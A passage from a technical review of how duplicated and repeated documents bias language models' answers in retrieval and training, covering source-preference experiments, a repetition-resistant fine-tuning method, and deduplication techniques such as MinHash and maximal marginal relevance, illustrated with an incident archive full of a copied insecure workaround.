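Each prompt in the experiment contains two tables about the same fictional person, building, company or other entity. The tables differ in one value. For example, one gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The prompt then asks for her date of birth and offers the two dates as answers A and B. Since Sarah Kim doesn't exist, the model has no memorised answer.

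Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 of these pairs from 373 fictional entities and tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They first left out the sources to check that the altered values were as plausible as the originals, and the models chose the altered value 49 to 54 per cent of the time. They also showed every pair in both orders, because many models tend to pick the first or second table regardless of what it contains.

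They also invented the sources, so that no model could rely on what it had learned about a real newspaper. The four types were government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers from fictional towns, private individuals with common names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

The source-preference score measures how much the sources change the answer. If table A comes from source x and table B from source y, the score is

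P(A | sources x and y) − P(A | no sources),

where each P(A) is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". Suppose a model gives answer A 55 per cent without sources, and 70 per cent when a government agency supplies table A and a social media user supplies table B. The score is then 15 points in favour of the agency. The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for that date or that position. Averaging over all pairs and both orders gives the model's preference for one type of source over another.

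Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". The combined ranking of the 13 models put government agencies first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference for larger circulation disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article number, so the models were not just responding to a large number.

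The ranking describes how the models behave, not which sources are right. Schuster and colleagues point out that a physicist may be more credible than a newspaper on physics.

### Two sources, or one source twice

The next tests set a government agency, the most favoured type of source, against social media users, the least favoured. The agency's table always appeared once. The researchers strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the score moved from a baseline in which each side had one source and one table.

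| Social media side | Sources | Copies of the table | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

In the first and third arrangements, all 13 models ended up favouring the social media answer. In the second, they kept their original preference for the government answer.

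Two users who agree provide some extra evidence, at least if they found the information independently, but repeating one user's table adds none. A model that weighed the evidence would therefore respond about equally to the first two arrangements and ignore the repetition in the third. But a second name moved the score by only 6 points, while a second copy under the same name moved it by 30. Both together moved it by 34, close to the sum of the separate effects. So most of the apparent effect of a majority in the first arrangement comes from the second copy of the text.

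Some of the shift could come from the model picking a table at random. It would then give the social media answer half the time with two tables and two thirds of the time with three, a shift of 17 points, but the measured shift is almost twice as large.

Most models favoured a table with a named source over an unattributed one when each appeared once, but they favoured the unattributed table when it alone was repeated. The bias toward the repeated table was stronger when neither table had a source, which suggests that naming a credible source offers some protection against the effect of repetition.

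These results don't show whether the effect comes from the repeated words or from the number of separate tables. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) separated the two in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* by giving four small models the same 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four. No text was repeated, but splitting it into four records raised the relative probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. The increase remained when they held the length and the number of record slots constant and varied only how many slots contained text. Joining four separate pieces of evidence into one record lowered the relative probability by 9 to 32 points.

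A RAG system that splits long documents into passages may therefore count a long document as several sources. The same effect might explain part of the difference between the separate and merged tables in Schuster and colleagues' test, since merging the tables reduced both the number of copies and the number of tables.

In the invoicing example, about one search in seven returned a security standard among its five passages. These experiments suggest that a model could favor the workaround even then, because three or four of the other passages would usually recommend it. Reports by different engineers resemble the first arrangement, which had the largest effect. However, a standard and an incident report don't contradict each other as directly as two dates of birth do. A model might accept both the standard's rule and the report's account of what one engineer did, and still have to decide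 what to recommend.

### The illusory truth effect in people and models

People show a similar bias, called the illusory truth effect. They tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, even when it contradicts something they know. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the first demonstration, in 1977, in which students rated statements in three sessions two weeks apart and gave the repeated ones higher ratings, whether true or false.

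The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Nobody has established that the same thing happens inside a language model, so models may resemble people only in the outcome.

Bouleimen and colleagues tested for the effect in four models playing a social media user. Each model read five short feeds that all contained the same post, then rated that post and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Gemma-3-4B rated the repeated post as more true. Qwen2.5-7B rated it higher on every measure, including interest and importance, so the effect was not specific to truth. Llama-3.1-8B rated it slightly higher for truth and lower on other measures. Repetition did not affect GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, but slightly lowered its ratings on other measures.

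The study compared repeated posts with posts the models had never seen, so a single exposure might have had the same effect as five. The feeds also contained no opposing claim. Schuster and colleagues' experiment did include one, and all 13 models still responded to repetition, including the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models from the feed study.

### Prompting and training against repetition

Telling a model to ignore repetition can reduce its effect. When Schuster and colleagues instructed models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility, and disregard simple repetition, the models' original source preferences grew stronger. In some models, the instruction reduced the effect of repetition more than the effect of a true majority, as it should. But only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to the ranking it had without repetition.

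They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer with and without repetition. The method uses two copies of the model, a teacher that stays unchanged and a student that is fine-tuned. Each training example pairs a prompt in which both tables appear once with a version that repeats one of them.

The loss has two parts. The first penalises any difference between the student's and the teacher's answer probabilities on the version without repetition, so that the student keeps its original source preferences. The second, which has four times the weight, compares the student's answer to the repeated version with the teacher's answer to the version *without* repetition, so that the student learns to respond as though the extra table were absent. A further 200 training steps used only the first part, to restore more of the original preferences.

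The student's training examples aren't labelled to show which table is correct, so the researchers don't need to know. But the method also preserves any tendency the original model had to misjudge sources.

They trained on newspapers and individuals and tested on government agencies and social media users, with entities that had not appeared in training. The results are averages over seven training runs.

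| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 → 9.55 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government and social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

In the first conflict, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent, and 72.5 per cent of the original preference remained. In the second, the effect fell by 78.3 per cent and the preference for the government increased. The "after" figures reflect both training and a prompt asking the model to consider the credibility of the sources, so training alone does not account for the whole improvement.

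Gemma-3-4B initially preferred government sources to social media by only 3.4 points, which a shift of 33 points could easily reverse. The training took less than an hour, but it has only been shown to work on this one small model, with exact copies of short tables. It is not yet known whether it would work with near-duplicates, such as incident reports with different dates and server names. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates beforehand would have solved the problem in their experiment, but real document collections are harder to clean.

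### When all the passages agree

Repetition has much less effect when the passages do not conflict. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested four models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,900 questions about fictional events. The models could answer almost none of the questions without documents. Each document alone contained enough information for GPT-4o to answer the question.

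The researchers gave each model one document, several exact copies of it, several paraphrases of it written by another language model, or documents about the same event from different genres: news, blogs, social media, corporate texts and encyclopedia articles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with one document and with five.

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
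|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

Copies and paraphrases did not consistently improve results. The smallest model gained up to 3.7 points from two or three copies, but the 3B model lost 3.3 points with five. Models gave between 17 and 47 per cent more correct answers with five genres than with five copies.

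Ross and colleagues checked whether the extra documents helped only because one of them happened to state the answer in the expected words. They retested the 8B model on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer as an exact phrase or a close variant. It answered 41.7 per cent correctly with one document, 42.9 per cent with five copies and 64.7 per cent with five genres, so the benefit did not depend on finding the exact phrase.

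They attribute the benefit to diversity itself, but their results suggest a simpler explanation for much of it, which is that some genres are easier for a model to use. The 12B model answered 82.4 per cent of questions correctly with a single encyclopedia article and 58.1 per cent with a single social media text. A set of five genres always includes an encyclopedia article, and the 12B model did no better with all five (80.1 per cent) than with the encyclopedia article alone. The other three models did better with five, by 2.5 to 7.1 points, but this is far less than their gain over an average single document. The comparison with a single encyclopedia article is approximate because the single-genre figures come from a somewhat larger set of questions. A fairer test of diversity would compare five genres with the most useful single document for each question.

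Copies don't help because a model that cannot find the answer in a document will probably miss it in an identical copy too. A document by another author may state the answer more clearly.

### Paraphrases and persuasion

On controversial questions, paraphrases of one document can influence a model more than separate documents do. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built GroupQA, a set of 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other. He first recorded each model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents arguing for the opposite answer. These were either different documents or a GPT-4o model's paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

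| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When a model changed its answer, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. Llama-3.1-70B was also more likely to change its answer after one or two different documents than after the same number of paraphrases, but at higher numbers, paraphrases were more likely to change it.

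The columns differ by 6 to 12 points on a random sample of 200 questions. Any one of the smaller differences could be chance, although all four point the same way. The columns also differ in more than repetition. People presumably wrote most of the web documents, while a language model wrote all the paraphrases, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured text generated by language models. Paraphrasing the different documents as well would make the comparison fairer. An automatic judge also rated three quarters of GroupQA's documents as weak evidence.

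Naphade also tested prompts that already contained one document on each side. The models then needed more documents to change their answer, and paraphrases had less influence. Different documents became relatively more effective in Llama-3.1-70B, but not consistently in the other models. He recommends deliberately retrieving opposing documents. In the invoicing case, that would mean making sure one of the standards or repair reports reaches the prompt.

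Models also differ in whether they accept more claims when the supporting reports are exact copies or are worded differently. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked models to judge claims after showing them news reports from invented outlets. Gemini Pro accepted 100 per cent of claims supported by three differently worded reports and 76 per cent of those supported by three identical ones. Llama 3.2 accepted 34 per cent with differently worded reports and 71 per cent with identical ones. Gemini Pro's higher rate for differently worded reports does not show that it could tell where they came from, because different wording did not make them independent. Someone who wanted to mislead it would therefore only need to reword the same report.

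### How the results fit together

Schuster and colleagues measured which of two answers a model chooses, whereas Ross and colleagues measured whether it can find the only answer available. The frequency formula for training, p = n₁/(n₁ + n₂), roughly illustrates the difference, although it does not hold exactly for passages in a prompt. When two passages disagree and each appears once, adding a second copy of the first raises its share from 50 to 67 per cent. When nothing contradicts the first passage, n₂ is zero and its share is already 100 per cent, so more copies cannot raise it.

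Repetition can therefore do harm when documents conflict, even if it does no good when they agree. An experiment that measured accuracy only with agreeing documents would make duplicates seem wasteful but harmless.

Ross and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Naphade's, because different documents helped more than paraphrases in Ross and colleagues' study, but paraphrases changed more answers in Naphade's. The difference in tasks may explain this. A model extracting a fact benefits from a second explanation, especially a clearer one, and every document in Ross and colleagues' study was sufficient by itself. A model has to weigh an argument against what it learned in training before it changes its answer to a controversial question, and a different document might contain a worse argument than the one before it. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them.

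The two studies of conflict also differ in how strongly repetition affected the models. In Naphade's study, paraphrases had less effect when the prompt already contained an opposing document. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the prompt always contained an opposing document, yet a single extra copy was enough to reverse every model's preference. Their facts were fictional and equally plausible, so the models could choose between them only by source, order and repetition, whereas Naphade's models usually had some prior knowledge of the question. If prior knowledge limits the effect, repetition should be most dangerous on obscure subjects, which models know little about.

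### Models that reason before answering

Schuster and colleagues gave the models only two answers to choose from and measured the probabilities of "A" and "B", without letting the models write anything first. In normal use, a model could respond that the sources disagree. In an earlier test without repetition, they added the option "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, but Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59 per cent of the probability when there were no sources. The repetition tests did not include this option. None of the 13 models had more than 72 billion parameters, and a larger model that reasons step by step might detect that two tables are identical.

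Naphade tested step-by-step reasoning and found that it changed the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. His prompt asked for reasoning only after the model had given its first answer, so the reasoning may have mainly defended that answer. He also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had influenced it most, and compared its reply with the effect of removing each document. The reply was correct for only 26 per cent of questions, so asking a model what influenced it is a poor way to detect repetition bias.

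*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) is the closest test of recent models. It gives models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report has a 65 per cent chance of being correct. The researchers varied how closely the three reports from one source depend on each other, from 0, where their errors are independent, to 1, where they are copies. The prompt states this dependence, so the probability of the hidden fact can be calculated exactly.

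Three copies of a report should count as one source, unlike three independent reports that agree, which should count as three. The table compares these correct weights with the ones Claude Haiku 5.5 gave when its reasoning was switched off.

| Dependence between the reports | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
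| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku treated three copies almost as three independent reports, although the prompt contained the information needed to discount them. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, three copies from one source should raise the probability of the repeated answer to 65 per cent. The weight Haiku gave them corresponds to about 86 per cent.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned briefly before answering, matched the correct weights almost exactly at the two middle levels. A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, did not reason and gave the reports too little weight. The researchers did not test Opus and Sol with reasoning switched off, so the difference could come from reasoning or from their being stronger models.

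They also succeeded on an easier problem than a RAG system presents. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how dependent they were, which turned the task into a probability calculation. Incident reports don't come with a measure of their dependence. Clues about origin in the prompt may not be enough either, since Shao, Rezaei and Kamali cite *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) for the finding that models do not always use the cues they recognise. Nobody seems to have repeated Schuster and colleagues' experiment on the latest reasoning models.

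Shao, Rezaei and Kamali also tried a common remedy, telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source. This made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies, but less accurate when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction faithfully, so when the reports were independent, they discarded four valid reports out of six. Their answers, which had been nearly perfect without the instruction, were then typically off by about 20 percentage points. A company that told its assistant to count each group of similar incident reports once would make the same mistake wherever several engineers had independently tested a repair.

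## Removing duplicates: how it works and what it leaves behind

A developer can delete copies before training, or before an assistant searches the documents, instead of asking a model to discount them. A deduplication program finds groups of documents with the same or nearly the same text and keeps one from each group. In the invoicing archive, this would reduce the 40 reports based on one template to a single report. It would leave the 20 workaround reports that engineers wrote independently, so the workaround would still be the most common advice.

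### Exact copies

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always produce the same number, and different texts almost never do. A deduplication program computes this number for each document and discards the document if an earlier one produced the same number. Comparing every pair of texts directly would take far too long, because a billion documents form about 500 quadrillion pairs.

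Changing a single character changes the number, so this method misses a copy of a report if its date has changed. Programs often ignore differences in capitalization and spacing, but they can't ignore every date and server name unless they can recognize them.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, also looked for copied passages inside otherwise different documents. They sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, which puts repeated passages next to each other. They then deleted the repeats of any passage of at least 50 tokens. They reasoned that people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one is copying the other or both are quoting the same source. That is plausible for 50 tokens, but many engineers could independently write a phrase as short as "disabled certificate verification".

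### Near-duplicates

The usual method for finding near-duplicates is MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used it to build FineWeb, a public web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which they describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

1. It lists every run of five consecutive words in a document, known as a 5-gram. A 100-word report has 96 of them.
2. It applies 112 different hash functions to every 5-gram and keeps only the smallest number that each function produces. These 112 numbers are the document's signature.
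3. It divides the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.
4. It groups matching documents into clusters. If A and B both match C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other.
5. It keeps one document from each cluster, chosen at random, and deletes the others.

The method works because the signatures reflect how much text two documents share. Let s be the number of 5-grams that occur in both documents, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Each hash function is equally likely to give its smallest value to any of the 5-grams in the two documents. The documents have the same minimum only if the 5-gram with that value occurs in both, which has probability s.

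All eight numbers in a band therefore agree with probability s⁸, and at least one differs with probability 1 − s⁸. The probability that all 14 bands fail to match is (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so the documents match with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

At a similarity of 0.5, s⁸ is about 0.004 and the result is about 5 per cent. The next table compares this with Lee and colleagues' settings, 450 bands of 20 numbers each.

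| Similarity | Match probability, 14 bands of 8 | Match probability, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |

More numbers give a sharper boundary, but Penedo and colleagues accepted some uncertainty near it to save computation and storage. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) also uses 14 bands of eight, on runs of characters, but accepts a match only if the similarity estimated from the signatures is at least 0.8.

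Suppose two 100-word reports come from the same template and differ only in the date and the server name, one word each. Each differing word appears in five 5-grams, so the reports share 86 of their 96 5-grams. Their similarity is 86/106, or 0.81, and the match probability is about 95 per cent. Clustering groups most of the pairs that fail to match directly, because a copy needs to match only one member of the group. The 40 copies would almost certainly form a single cluster.

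Suppose two engineers write 100-word reports independently but paste in the same 40-word error message. The reports share 36 of 156 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.23, and MinHash has about a 0.01 per cent chance of matching them. MinHash therefore catches copied templates but not similar reports written independently. It works as intended, since it is designed to compare the wording of reports rather than their recommendations.

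It can also miss copies when the texts are very short. A 12-word report has only eight 5-grams, and a different server name in the middle changes five of them, which again gives a similarity of 0.23. The mitigation texts in Ahmed and colleagues' study averaged 12 tokens, so a company should compare whole reports or use shorter runs of words.

It also matters which copy the program keeps. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system for corpora that keep growing, as an incident archive does. It stores the bands of earlier collections of documents and discards any new document that shares one, so the older version survives. If an engineer added a 15-word warning to a copy of the 100-word template, the similarity would still be 0.86, and the program would almost certainly delete the corrected report and keep the original. Choosing at random from 40 copies would keep the corrected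 one only one time in 40, so someone has to select it to be sure it is kept.

### Why developers deduplicate training corpora

Lee and colleagues helped make the case for deduplication with early results from C4, a corpus of about 360 million web documents. C4's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but about 3 per cent of the documents were still near-duplicates. Most clusters of near-duplicates had only two members, but the largest had 250,933. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times.

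They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original corpus and on two deduplicated versions, and generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original corpus, 1.9 per cent of the tokens the model generated belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the corpus. The figure was 0.19 per cent after removing near-duplicate documents and 0.14 per cent after removing repeated passages. Deduplication left less text to train on but did not make the models worse overall at predicting new text.

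Some memorisation remained after deduplication. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that the models trained on deduplicated data memorised less, and suggested that no method efficient enough for a huge corpus can remove every duplicate.

Repetition also makes models worse at predicting text they have not trained on. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added duplicates to a deduplicated corpus and trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on it. In each run, 90 per cent of the training tokens came from documents used once. The other 10 per cent came from a smaller pool of documents, each repeated the same number of times. Total training was fixed, so the model might train on 1 per cent of the corpus ten times, or on 0.01 per cent a thousand times.

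The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. The worst case was about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool for the smallest model and about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token pool for the largest.

Their explanation is that a model can memorise a tiny pool without using much capacity, while a large pool repeated a few times is not very different from new text. A medium-sized pool takes too much capacity to memorise easily and repeats often enough to distort what the model learns about everything else. The same pattern appeared in a simple linear regression with duplicated data, so it probably doesn't depend on the design of language models.

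At its worst number of repeats, the 344-million-parameter model only matched a model trained without repeats using about two thirds as much compute. The paper's title is stronger than this result. The loss on new text rose by at most 4.2 per cent, which corresponds to a lot of compute only because further training reduces the loss so slowly. The two-thirds figure also depends on a curve fitted to six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues are more certain that the peak exists than of its exact effect.

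Neither study measured whether deduplication improves a model's advice, but the frequency formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. In the burns example, if the 30 sentences about butter were copies of one page and the 10 about water were independent, deduplication would reduce the probability of "butter" from 75 per cent to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If all 40 were independent, the probability would stay at 75 per cent.

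### Duplicates in document stores

In a RAG system, duplicates also take up places in the top-k results that other documents could fill. They come from several sources. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) lists duplicate documents, boilerplate such as legal notices, and the overlap that developers often leave between consecutive passages when they split a document. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adds that a system combining several search methods can return the same stored passage more than once.

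Schelpe measured how much text a program could save by removing only exact copies.

| Material | Reduction |
|---|---|
| 22.2 million passages from research benchmarks | 0.16% |
| 1,526 passages from successive versions of Wikipedia articles and papers, and from a question-and-answer site | 24.03% |
| 5,000 chatbot conversations in which each request resends the whole history | 80.34% |

Only the first two rows concern document stores. The repetition in the conversations comes from resending earlier messages, not from retrieval. Schelpe assembled the material in the second row to resemble a company's files, so the 24 per cent illustrates what a company might find. Even so, the contrast with the benchmarks suggests that tests on clean research data underestimate the problem.

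Schelpe also checked whether removing copies changed the answers of four commercial models. Five other language models compared the answers with and without copies, and a human reviewed the pairs that most of them had judged materially different. After the review, the upper confidence limit for the rate of material differences was below 5 per cent for all four commercial models, even in a test where the filter removed 72 per cent of the text. Schelpe works for a company and used his own deduplication program, although anyone can reproduce the filter in one line of code. The human review could only lower the number of differences, because it covered only pairs already judged different.

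Schelpe's passages probably rarely contradicted each other, unlike those in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. His result therefore suggests that removing exact copies is safe for ordinary questions, but it isn't evidence that removing them protects a model when sources disagree.

Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System*, tested filters for near-duplicate passages. They split 2,067 encyclopedia passages in 18 ways, then measured how many of the resulting pieces each filter removed and how much of the relevant text a search still found afterwards (recall).

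| Filter | Pieces removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71.4% |
| Exact copies, ignoring case and spacing | 0.63% | 71.5% |
| MinHash | 0.86% | 71.5% |
| Same names of people, places and so on | 6.37% | 70.6% |
| Similar embeddings | 8.40% | 71.2% |
| Le Huy and colleagues' method | 9.75% | 70.0% |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts on similar subjects have similar lists. Comparing embeddings can catch paraphrases that MinHash misses, but two texts on the same subject may have similar embeddings without containing the same information.

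Le Huy and colleagues therefore use embeddings only to find the five stored pieces closest to a new one. A second model processes the new piece together with each of the five. It estimates the probability that the two are duplicates and, in doubtful cases, how much content they do not share. Each comparison counts as one vote, and the program removes the new piece only if a majority is for removal.

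Their method removed the most text, but the comparison did not establish how many of the removed pieces were really duplicates, so this does not show that it was the most accurate. It also had the lowest recall, though the loss was small. The results come from a single collection with few copies, and MinHash would have much more to remove in an incident archive full of templates.

### Choosing passages that differ

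Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) leaves the document store unchanged and adjusts the ranking for each question. The program chooses the most relevant passage first. For every further place, it chooses the passage with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity,

where similarity means similarity to the closest passage already chosen. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1, the formula is ordinary ranking by relevance, and lower values penalise repetition more.

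Suppose a copy of the workaround template has taken the first place. The relevance and similarity values below are invented.

| Candidate for the next place | Relevance | Similarity to the template | Score at λ = 0.7 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the template | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.345 | −0.025 |
| Independent workaround report | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.385 | 0.075 |
| Repair report | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.380 | 0.100 |
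| Security standard | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.150 |

Ordinary ranking would choose another copy. MMR chooses an independent workaround report at λ = 0.7 and the security standard at λ = 0.5. A low λ helps here because the standard is different and useful, but it could equally bring in a passage that is different because it is irrelevant. MMR also does not measure whether two passages disagree, so it penalizes a repair report for describing the fault in the same words as the template, even though the report recommends the opposite.

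*Finding the Right Balance* (2026) concludes that the value of such methods depends on how redundant the collection is. Ordinary similarity search broke down even when only roughly one pair of passages in a thousand was a near-duplicate. In the invoicing archive, the 40 copies form 780 of the 2,415 possible pairs, or 32 per cent, so MMR should help a great deal. The experiments that added redundancy used a small, old model to write the answers, so the threshold may differ for current models.

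### The archive without its copies

If MinHash merges only the 40 template copies, the archive shrinks from 70 documents to 31: 21 workaround reports, eight repair reports and the two security standards. The workaround's share falls from 86 per cent to 21/31, or 68 per cent.

With k = 5 and the same random draws as before, the probability that all five passages recommend the workaround is

(21/31) × (20/30) × (19/29) × (18/28) × (17/27) ≈ 0.12.

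| Result of a search | 70 documents | 31 documents |
|---|---|---|
| All five passages recommend the workaround | 45% | 12% |
| At least three recommend it | 98% | 82% |
| No repair report among the five | 53% | 20% |
| No security standard among the five | 86% | 70% |

The model would now receive at least one repair report in 80 per cent of searches, up from 47 per cent. This is a substantial improvement for a model that weighs its passages carefully. The improvement could be larger in practice, because the 40 copies no longer rise together in the ranking and take all five places.

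An assistant that recommends whatever most passages recommend would still suggest the workaround in 82 per cent of searches. Fine-tuning on the remaining incident reports has a similar result. The workaround accounts for 21 of these 29 reports, so a model that matched their frequencies would always give it at temperature zero. Deduplication changes which answer is most common only if copies had put that answer ahead. If the archive had five independent workaround reports instead of 20, deduplication would leave six workaround reports and eight repairs, making the repair the most common answer.

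Deduplication can also remove good advice. Suppose the eight repair reports followed a template of their own, perhaps because a careful engineer had written one for colleagues. MinHash would merge them too, leaving 21 workaround reports among 24 documents. The workaround's share would then be 88 per cent, slightly higher than before deduplication.

### Merging by meaning

A program could compare embeddings instead of wording and merge every report that recommends the same thing. The archive might then contain three documents, one each for the workaround, the repair and the security rule. All three would fit in the prompt, and each recommendation would appear only once.

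There is also a reason to remove texts with duplicate meanings from training corpora. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how different texts change a model's parameters during training. They altered 1,000 web texts in several ways, including translating them into Chinese, French and German. In small models, the direction of the change depended mostly on superficial features such as the language. In more capable models, a text and its translation changed the parameters in increasingly similar directions, so two texts with the same meaning acted more like exact copies.

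Such texts are also common in large corpora that developers have already deduplicated. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from one such corpus. They found that, as the sample grew, the similarity between closest neighbours rose faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a corpus of text generated by language models, this happened at about a tenth of the sample size.

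In their mathematical model, n differently worded documents with one meaning carry as much separate information as

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

unrelated documents, where ρ measures how far the meaning determines the change to the parameters. If ρ is 0.5, the 20 independent workaround reports are worth about 1.9 unrelated ones. The 20 reports still have considerable influence, because their changes to the parameters partly add up in one direction. A capable model may therefore learn the workaround from them almost as strongly as from copies, although Kazdan and colleagues tested altered versions of the same text, not accounts by different people.

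But merging by meaning has serious drawbacks. "Switch off certificate verification" and "Never switch off certificate verification" have nearly the same words and subject, so their embeddings may be very close. A program that merged them might keep the workaround and delete the rule against it.

Merging would also discard evidence about the repair, because a repair with eight independent successes would look the same as one that a single engineer had tried once.

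The count of genuine incidents would disappear too. Sixty workaround reports may mean that engineers switched verification off 60 times, possibly on 60 machines that are still insecure. The security team needs a list of those machines to switch it back on, and the count is evidence that the fault keeps returning and deserves a permanent fix. MinHash already loses some of this information, because 40 copies of a template can describe either 40 separate incidents or one outage reported 40 times. Only details such as the date and server name distinguish the two, and MinHash treats them as minor differences in wording.

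Removing repeated passages from inside documents could also delete an attribution and leave the claim. Lee and colleagues point out that the text naming a source often recurs across documents. For example, an incident report might lose the standard line identifying who reviewed it.

A program can avoid most of these losses by recording the duplicate count. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one document from each cluster and gives it a weight. The weight rises with the size of the cluster, but only up to a limit, because very large clusters are often spam or boilerplate. The corpus's software can also keep every document and label it with its cluster and the cluster's size. Training with the weights deliberately restores some of the repetition. This makes sense on the web, where copied pages can be better than unique ones, but in the invoicing archive it would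 bring back the workaround's advantage.

The company could instead keep all 70 documents for its staff and let the assistant search only the 31. It should probably leave the duplicate count out of the prompt, because a note such as "this text appears in 40 reports" might influence a model the way circulation and follower figures did in Schuster and colleagues' tests.

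## When the number of copies does indicate quality

Removing copies improves the invoicing archive because most of them repeat the same insecure step. But on the open web, removing every duplicate can make a corpus worse. Several teams that build training corpora found that pages with a moderate number of copies are, on average, better training text than pages that appear only once. Some now use the duplicate count to decide how often a model trains on a page.

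### Deduplicating across crawls

FineWeb draws on Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web, known as crawls, since 2007. Penedo and colleagues first ran MinHash across all 96 crawls they had, working from newest to oldest and removing any page that closely matched one they had already kept. This reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed as much as 90 per cent of the oldest crawls.

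A model with 1.71 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion of the tokens left after deduplication, scored little better than one trained on text with all its duplicates. It also scored far below a model trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier public corpus.

To find out why, they examined a crawl from late 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had been kept and another on the removed text, after deduplicating that text separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. In the samples they read, the kept text had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting. They report that 10 per cent of the text was kept, although their token counts suggest about 6 per cent.

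Many of the duplicates came from Common Crawl revisiting the same web addresses, not from people copying each other. A page that stays online for years therefore appears in many crawls. Suppose each of 50 crawls contains the same 100 lasting pages, plus 20 junk pages that appear in no other crawl. Junk then makes up 20 of the 120 pages in each crawl, or 17 per cent. Deduplication across all 50 crawls leaves 100 lasting pages and 1,000 junk pages, which raises the junk share to 91 per cent. The oldest crawl keeps only its 20 junk pages, because newer crawls already contain its lasting pages.

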